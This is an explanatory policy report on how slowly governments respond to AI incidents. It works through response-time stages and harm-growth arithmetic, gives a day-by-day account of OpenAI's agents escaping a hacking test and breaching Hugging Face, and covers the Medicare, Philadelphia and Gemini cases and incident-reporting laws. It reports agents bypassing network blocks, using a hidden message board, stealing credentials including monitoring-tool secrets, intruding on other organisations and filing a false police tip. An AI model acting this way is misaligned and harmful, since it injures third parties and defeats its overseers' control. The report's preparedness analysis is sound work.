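# Slow government response to fast-moving AI incidents: causes, consequences and preparations

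## How a government response unfolds, and why hours matter

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds. The cause can be a malfunction, such as hospital software ranking patients wrongly, or misuse, such as a fraudster using a chatbot. It can also be an action nobody instructed the system to take, for example by an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as running programs or using websites with little human supervision. Some incidents spread across organisations and borders within hours or days, but a government may take weeks to learn of the event, understand it, find a legal power to act and agree who should use it.

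Concern about slow government responses to AI incidents predates the best-known case, the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to "time-sensitive" threats from AI, and noted that the country's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025), though listing them does not by itself make a response faster.

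Official definitions of an AI incident differ. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". According to techUK, a British technology trade association, the OECD's most severe category is the "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a term based on conduct instead of damage. In a "control incident", an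 agent's uninstructed actions compromise its operator's limits.

Suppose an agent escapes its test environment but causes no damage. The OECD would call this a hazard, though under the American definitions it may already be an incident. Many safety regimes would call it a near miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An authority that waits for damage before treating the event as an incident will start work later than one that does not, and calculations further on give a rough idea of how much that delay matters.

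### The five stages

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually hold the activity logs and can shut a model down. Victims may notice an incident first because it affects their own machines. Technical agencies give the government expertise. The main one in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI), part of the national standards institute, NIST ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI). Britain has the AI Security Institute. Regulators hold powers under particular laws, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Political leaders get involved when a measure is costly or agencies disagree. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington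 think tank, points out that technical expertise sits mostly in a handful of companies, so an official who could order a stop will often depend on the company to explain what needs to be stopped.

Between the start of an incident and a public measure against it lie five stages:

1. Detection: someone, usually the developer or a victim, notices that something is wrong.
2. Notification: a company or victim makes the first report to a public authority.
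3. Assessment: officials establish what happened, how far it has spread and how bad it could become.
4. Decision: someone with the authority to do so chooses a measure.
5. Action: the measure takes effect. A company switches off a model, say, or a network operator cuts its access.

Response time is the sum of the five delays:

T = t(detection) + t(notification) + t(assessment) + t(decision) + t(action)

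In a hypothetical incident, detection takes 48 hours, notification 24, assessment 24, decision 18 and action 6, for a total response time of 120 hours. Instant notification would reduce the total to 96. Reducing it to 48 would mean saving 72 hours, which is longer than any single stage, so responders would have to shorten more than one. In practice, stages can also overlap, which is one of the easier ways to save time. For example, a minister can order a precaution while experts are still debating.

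The delay in responding to an incident begins when the incident does, but reporting deadlines generally have to run from its discovery. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for example, proposes giving AI providers 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, which would then coordinate containment (stopping the spread) where necessary. This would limit the delay between discovery and notification, but not the delay before discovery. Notification also involves a trade-off, because a provider may need time with its experts to tell whether an event counts as an incident, while the agency may need to hear immediately if it is to contain anything. To address this, the paper suggests a named contact on each side and a telephone line staffed around the clock, like the one the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs.

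Other writers divide the sequence differently, mostly because they have a different responder in mind. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also has five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report), but they describe a company's work, and notifying the government is the ninth of ten voluntary practices. The agencies want companies to apply the practices throughout an incident rather than in the order listed. Still, notification is a late item on the company's list, while a government's own work can begin at that point. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses detection, verification, response and recovery, and splits response into containment and then "threat neutralization", on the reasoning that lifting containment too early would restore the original danger. Neither sequence has a separate step for the decision, which can be the hard one for a government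 because it has to find both a power and a person entitled to use it.

### Slow law and slow reaction

People who complain that government is too slow for AI may mean one of two things. The first is the pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. David Collingridge gave a classic account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to control, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a current form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

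Collingridge's dilemma would be a problem even for a fast legislature. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) adds that legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down: legislation is often gridlocked, rule-making has "ossified", and court cases move slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. In the Microsoft antitrust case of 2001, a US appeals court was judging conduct from six years earlier, and observed that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

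The other complaint is about slow reaction during an event, when delays are measured in hours rather than years. A regulator with modern powers can still have nobody on duty on a Saturday night, while an agency with only an old, general statute may move quickly if its staff have rehearsed. Fixing slow law requires legislators, but fixing slow reaction requires duty rosters, contact lists and practice. CNAS also treats "policy agility" and "incident response" as separate capacities that a government has to build.

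They are not independent, though. Slow law lengthens a reaction at almost every stage after detection:

- Where no law requires a report, notification depends on goodwill. Policymakers and researchers often learn of serious incidents only through voluntary disclosure, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026).
- Where legislators have not paid for expertise, assessment drags. The same commentary puts CAISI's annual funding at roughly $10 million, against about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.
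- Where nobody has fixed a threshold, officials have to argue about one mid-crisis. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should set off an emergency response.
- Where no statute confers a power, a decision may have nothing to act through. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, quotes a September 2025 finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that the UK government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

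A new law may fix one of these and leave the rest. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents. But as The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, puts it, "reporting is not response", and no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Crises often break legislative deadlocks, but the evidence from 2026 so far suggests that an AI emergency may not. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter based on *New York Times* reporting, recounts that Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill for an AI kill switch after the July intrusion but could not get enough interest, and that the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year. In Europe, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the intrusion, because the Act largely exempts research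 and testing before release. A similar incident in the autumn would have been subject to much the same rules.

### Three shapes of harm

How much a lost day matters depends on how the harm develops over time. Three simple patterns describe many cases. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real incident.

Start with harm that grows by doubling. A malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine behaves like this in its early phase, because every infected machine becomes a source of further infections. If H0 is the harm at the outset, d the doubling time and T the response time, the harm by the moment a measure takes effect is

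H(T) = H0 × 2^(T/d)

If the harm from an incident doubles every 12 hours, a response time of 120 hours allows ten doublings, and the harm ends at 1,024 times its starting level. A response time of 48 hours allows four doublings, and the harm ends at 16 times its starting level. The faster response takes 40% as long and leaves one sixty-fourth of the harm.

The harm falls 64-fold because every 12 hours saved halves it, and 72 hours is six doublings. The reduction would be the same if the response time had fallen from 200 hours to 128. It also doesn't matter which stage is shortened, so an hour off a lawyer's deliberations reduces the harm as much as an hour off detection. The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, however. With a doubling time of six hours, the same saving would cut the harm 4,096-fold, and with one of three days it would only halve it.

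Doubling also makes early harm look small. At hour 48 in the example, the harm is less than 2% of what it will be at hour 120. An official who asks for proof of serious damage before acting would see almost none at that point. A definition or reporting threshold that depends on damage already done can therefore delay the response while the harm grows. The example also gives some support to crude early measures. Suppose officials at hour 48 can't stop the spread but can slow it, so that the harm doubles every 24 hours from then on. By hour 120 it would reach 128 times its starting level, an eighth of what it would otherwise have been.

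When harm occurs at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the response time. Suppose a faulty system wrongly refuses 100 benefit claims an hour until someone turns it off. Cutting the response from 120 hours to 48 reduces the wrong refusals from 12,000 to 4,800, a factor of 2.5. That is well worth doing for the 7,200 people spared, but the same cut reduces harm by a much larger factor when the harm compounds.

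Some harm is complete before anyone reports it. If an intruder copies 50,000 medical records in six hours and the hospital notices on the second day, responding at hour 48 instead of hour 120 does not reduce the number of records stolen. The same applies to theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI model. Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. By acting quickly, responders may still be able to warn the next target or preserve evidence.

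| How the harm develops | Harm at 120 hours | Harm at 48 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 hours, starting from 10 infected machines | 10,240 machines | 160 machines | 64-fold |
| Accrues at 100 wrong refusals an hour | 12,000 refusals | 4,800 refusals | 2.5-fold |
| Complete after 6 hours | 50,000 records | 50,000 records | none |

Real incidents mix these shapes. A theft of model weights is over quickly, but the misuse that follows may continue steadily for months or spread from one criminal group to the next. Doubling also stops eventually. If only 5,000 vulnerable machines exist in the example above, all of them are infected by about hour 108, and the gain from responding at hour 48 instead of hour 120 falls from 64-fold to about 31-fold. A government that is very late can therefore become much faster without reducing the damage. Cutting its response from 240 hours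 to 168, for example, would gain nothing, because every machine would already be infected.

The formula also assumes that the measure will still work when it arrives, and it may not. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases in which it is impossible, and notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles. In such cases, delay not only adds to the damage but also makes the same order ineffective.

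### The time available

If harm doubles every d hours from an initial level H0, and L is the most harm a society will accept, the government has d × log2(L/H0) hours to respond. With a doubling time of 12 hours and a limit of 100 times the initial harm, that is about 80 hours, so a 48-hour response would be in time but a 120-hour response would be too late.

The claim that governments are a weak point in dealing with AI incidents can be tested by checking whether their response time exceeds the time in which anyone can still limit the harm. Evidence that officials were slow is not enough. If a developer takes a week to notice what its own model has done, even a fast government response would have made little difference, and the weak point is the developer's monitoring. If the developer or the victim can end the incident alone, a slow government may do little damage. If the harm is over in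 minutes, no human decision would have come in time, and only safeguards already in place could have helped. Government delay matters most when the harm is still growing after someone has detected it and only a public authority can order or coordinate the measure that would stop it. This could happen, for instance, because a company refuses to shut down its model or because the affected machines belong to hundreds of owners in several countries.

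## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, day by day

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its security team removed AI agents from its production systems, a week before anyone knew the agents were OpenAI's. The agents had been taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The public record is detailed enough to time most stages of the response, some to the minute.

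Most of those times come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and they call for some caution. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for smaller technology firms, complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. This complaint applies less to the break-in itself, because Hugging Face published its own post-mortem on 29 July. But OpenAI is the only source for the warnings inside the company in May and June. It commissioned an outside review from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

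### Six weeks of warnings

On 26 May, agents in training at OpenAI reached the internet in ways the company had tried to block. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of these cases and also saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. OpenAI does not describe any measures it took afterward.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test, ExploitGym, and found that the agents were also using a message board there. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their advice looks careless now, but a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so they had to judge whether the agents had gone beyond the test, which is harder than telling whether they were attacking something.

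Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service until it failed. The next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board, which other staff had seen in late May. By 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents were on the internet again.

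### From break-in to shutdown

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. They last stole from the company 44 hours later, at 00:54 on Monday 13 July, according to OpenAI's chronology. In between, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort real signals from noise, flagged the compromise, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, which would normally take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes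 "any day of the week", which suggests that it lost some time because of the weekend.

Hugging Face published that disclosure on Thursday 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still running. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, the company's monitoring raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs. During those five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's own network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

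On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. Staff there had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server during their own investigation. Once the two companies compared evidence, they linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents within the day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

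Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model and related models, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference (running the model to produce output) for the main model and the models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Ten days passed between the alert and the last shutdown, even though the developer controlled the machines and was willing to act. An official who orders a company to turn off a model should expect a similar delay unless the company keeps a good inventory of where its models are running.

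The table below groups these events and the official steps by stage. Days are counted from the break-in on 11 July, and a minus sign marks an earlier event.

| Stage | Date (2026) | Event | Days from break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | about 26 May | OpenAI team sees agents on the internet | −46 |
| Detection | 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | −14 |
| Detection | 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | −6 |
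| Detection | by 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | +2 |
| Detection | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a new alert | +8 |
| Notification | by 16 July | Hugging Face reports to law enforcement | +5 at the latest |
| Notification | 20 or 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission | +9 or +10 |
| Notification | no date given | US federal bodies learn of OpenAI's role | unknown |
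| Assessment | 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | +9 |
| Assessment | 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | +44 |
| Assessment | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | +46 |
| Decision | 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue | −14 |
| Decision | 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests | −4 |
| Decision | 3 August | 15 states ask OpenAI to halt the tests | +23 |
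| Action | 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | +2 |
| Action | 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping test runs | +8 |
| Action | 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test completely | +9 |
| Action | 25 July | OpenAI stops training and inference of the main model | +14 |
| Action | 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last related version | +18 |

### What public authorities knew and did

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first report to a public authority. It had told law enforcement by 16 July, but did not say which agencies it told or on what day.

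On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them before going public, as had Anthropic, which had just disclosed similar incidents, according to a report carried by Euronext. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. Neither source gives a date, but OpenAI did not know of its own role until 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission on one of those two days.

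It is less clear when US federal bodies knew. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, a software supplier and the two research organisations, but no public authority. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement may have gone to a federal agency, but that agency would have learned only that an unidentified AI system had attacked the company.

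Hugging Face ended the intrusion a week before anyone identified its source, and neither company mentions a public authority helping to end it. A faster government response could hardly have reduced Hugging Face's losses, because even if an authority had received the report on 13 July and acted within the hour, the agents would already have had the code repositories and the credentials.

Other companies remained in danger for longer. From 13 to 19 July the agents were still running, OpenAI did not know what they had done, and they could have broken into another company. If a faster government response could have made a difference after the break-in, it was during those six days.

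On 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it had a unit of 36 people to enforce them (The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

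In the United States, state governments were the first to act publicly. The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI on Monday 3 August (date confirmed by Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They argued that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and that its products may pose an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm" (State Attorneys General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve all relevant records. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely.

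The letter came three weeks after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI had blocked the test two weeks earlier, so the request to halt it could only serve as a condition for restarting it. The request to preserve records was also late, because OpenAI had already wiped and reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised. Wiping machines is a normal part of cleaning up after an intrusion, but it can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first. Officials can ask a company to keep its records before they understand an incident, so they could send such a request on the day they hear of it.

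On 24 August the Attorney General of Alabama, one of the 15 states, announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Unlike the letter, the subpoena legally requires OpenAI to respond. Alabama was still assessing the incident six weeks after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI published its technical report two days after the announcement anyway.

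### The moments a government could have used

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. If it had told a government agency about each warning as it arose, the agency would have had several chances to intervene, though the earliest would not have been the best.

In late May there were still 46 days in which to act, which was plenty of time, but there was little to justify a drastic step. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break rules but knew of no damage. An official could reasonably have asked for a closer look, and it might have been worthwhile, since OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had already written files to accounts on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

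The alert of 27 June left two weeks to act, but OpenAI's responders had seen the logs and decided that the test could continue, and an official who had only their summary would probably have agreed. However, the agency would already have had the May report on file. It could have noticed that agents had twice set up an unauthorised way of communicating, a month apart, which the people in charge of OpenAI's response on 5 July did not know.

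The best opportunity to intervene was probably between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI had found a serious compromise and the hacking tests had paused. The agency could have asked OpenAI to leave the tests off until somebody had explained how the agents were communicating. This would have delayed some research but would not have required an emergency shutdown order. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests restarted and inside Hugging Face four days after the restart. A pause of fixed length might only have postponed the break-in, so the agency would have had to make the restart conditional on an explanation. OpenAI could also have refused. The Commission, for example, could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for these models.

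Another chance came on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI system had attacked it. An agency with the May and June warnings on file would have known which company to call first. Without them, it could still have asked each frontier developer to compare its logs with Hugging Face's evidence. When OpenAI and Hugging Face did compare theirs, they found a match within a day, so a call on 16 July might have saved up to four days and perhaps prevented the theft of OpenAI's secrets on 19 July. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's address, which it may not have.

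The agency would also have needed staff at weekends. The alert of 27 June, the security incident of 5 July, the start of the break-in and the alert of 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

Early reports might not have helped. An agency that hears about every oddity in every hacking test will receive many unimportant reports, and the May observation might have gone unread. OpenAI failed to connect the warnings even though they were all within one company. Developers also can't report what they miss. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The same timeline includes an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, between the first two warnings. The public learned of it on 24 September, when the prime minister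 complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

### How far the case carries over to worse ones

A sceptic could reply that not much happened. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI's customers lost no data. The agents were trying to pass a test and did not aim to cause destruction. On this view, the incident is an embarrassing security failure that offers few lessons about catastrophes.

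The sceptic is partly right. The case cannot show how much damage an escaped agent could do at worst. It also doesn't show how a government would cope if a developer refused to shut down a model, because OpenAI shut its models down without an order. People usually answer the sceptic by imagining a worse incident. The DIGITAL SME Alliance asks what would happen if someone deliberately aimed the same capability at a victim, Forlini mentions a bank or a hospital, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". These worries are reasonable, but they concern what agents could do, and the July events provide only part of the evidence for them.

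The timings are better evidence about slow response, because most of them depended little on the value of what the agents took. OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible. A victim would probably have noticed more serious damage sooner, as a hospital does when its systems fail. But more serious damage would not necessarily have helped OpenAI, whose monitoring did not connect its agents to the attack even after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

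If harm had doubled every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, it would have grown 16-fold in the two days or so that Hugging Face took to remove the agents, and more than 130,000-fold in the 205 hours before OpenAI began stopping the test runs. Nothing in the real incident is known to have grown like this, and a real outbreak would run out of targets well before it grew 130,000-fold. But the gap between the two figures shows how much depended on Hugging Face removing the agents itself.

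Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It had AI-assisted detection, staff who worked around the clock and enough computing power to run its own AI model for the investigation after the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Many small firms, and probably many hospitals, have none of this. If the agents had entered fifty such organisations, each would have had to find and remove them separately. OpenAI could have stopped them all at the source, but until 20 July it did not know that its agents had attacked anyone.

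## How and when governments learn of an incident

Before 20 July, OpenAI did not know about its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it could not have told any government. Governments usually depend on developers to notice what their systems did, realise that it matters, and report it, either by choice or because a law requires it. If a developer fails at any of these steps, officials have to rely on somebody else finding out.

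Hugging Face detected the July intruders itself. According to Ortutay, the research lab Transluce found in September that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public heard about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws that several jurisdictions already had.

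### Three late reports

Early on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November record what happened next almost hour by hour, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

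OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42am on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They started validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

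In the email, OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia's security staff. The agency first contacted the company for details twelve days later, on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

The delay was risky even though the agent had not reached any personal information. The agent had got in through a flaw in a public web page, without an account or password, and another intruder could have done the same. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days before Services Australia did. The agency's staff were working on repairs within one working day of reading the email.

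In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate". It also criticises the government's own incident procedures, which suit malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise something this new. As a result, officials did not consider the wider implications early on.

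The second case involves a smaller act and a similar delay. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up witness sighting to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. The model had been generating example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

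The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts at least three separate intervals in the episode, and the police complaint combines two of them. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and nine more to report it. Nine days is slow for a report that could be made by phone, but most of the delay was in detection.

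Google's case is the least well documented. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test by Irregular, an outside security firm. The model got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, which would mean it had known since about late July. Neither they nor Ortutay mentions Google telling any government.

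| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip | Gemini intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July | May |
| Developer finds out | by 12 August | 28 September | about late July |
| Developer tells the public body affected | 10 September | 7 October | not applicable |
| Public learns | 24 September | 9 October | 18 September |
| Event to discovery | up to 55 days | 72 days | about two to three months |
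| Discovery to notification | at least 29 days | 9 days | unknown |
| Event to public disclosure | 98 days | 83 days | 110 to 140 days |

If a law had required OpenAI and Anthropic to report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and Anthropic would have had to call the police by 1 October, six days earlier than it did. Most of the delay would still have remained, including 58 of the 84 days before the Medicare report and 75 of the 81 days before the Philadelphia report.

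A deadline that starts at discovery also puts no pressure on a company to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review old runs. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about break-ins by its models during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether they had collected the logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading them. Casar had asked once before, and Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. To get incidents detected sooner, legislators would have to require developers to review their agents' activity within a fixed time. Such a duty to monitor is more expensive and harder to enforce than a duty to report.

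Victims could not make up for developers' slow reporting. Services Australia did not notice the break-in, and a police department that receives a plausible tip has no way of knowing that a language model wrote it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim did notice and had already gone public, and OpenAI told the European Commission within about a day of learning its own role. Developers may report faster when the victim already knows, but with so few cases it is hard to be sure.

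### What the law requires

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out, according to Fischer and Presta. The White House demanded immediate disclosure in October (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*), but binding reporting duties in the US come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a victim such as Hugging Face does not have to wait for the developer to do so. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which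 both take effect at the start of 2027, set a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days but use essentially the same definition of an incident.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not define this in days, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of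 the resolution.

Cybersecurity law has used staged reports for longer. The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many missed the deadline. DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025 and is stricter. A bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

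The American counterpart, CIRCIA, gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress passed it in 2022, but the reporting duty depends on a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast |
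|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |
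| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
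| Code of Practice (EU, voluntary) | Companies that sign | As in Article 55, with serious cybersecurity breaches named | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in critical sectors | Incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Major technology incidents | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from awareness; later updates |
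| CIRCIA (US, depends on a final rule) | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms |

The cyber rules are faster than the AI rules, and they also apply to a different party. NIS2, DORA and CIRCIA require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, while the AI laws require a report from the company whose model caused it. A government benefits from having both, since either party may notice first. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, though, the victims had noticed nothing, so requiring them to report would have produced no report.

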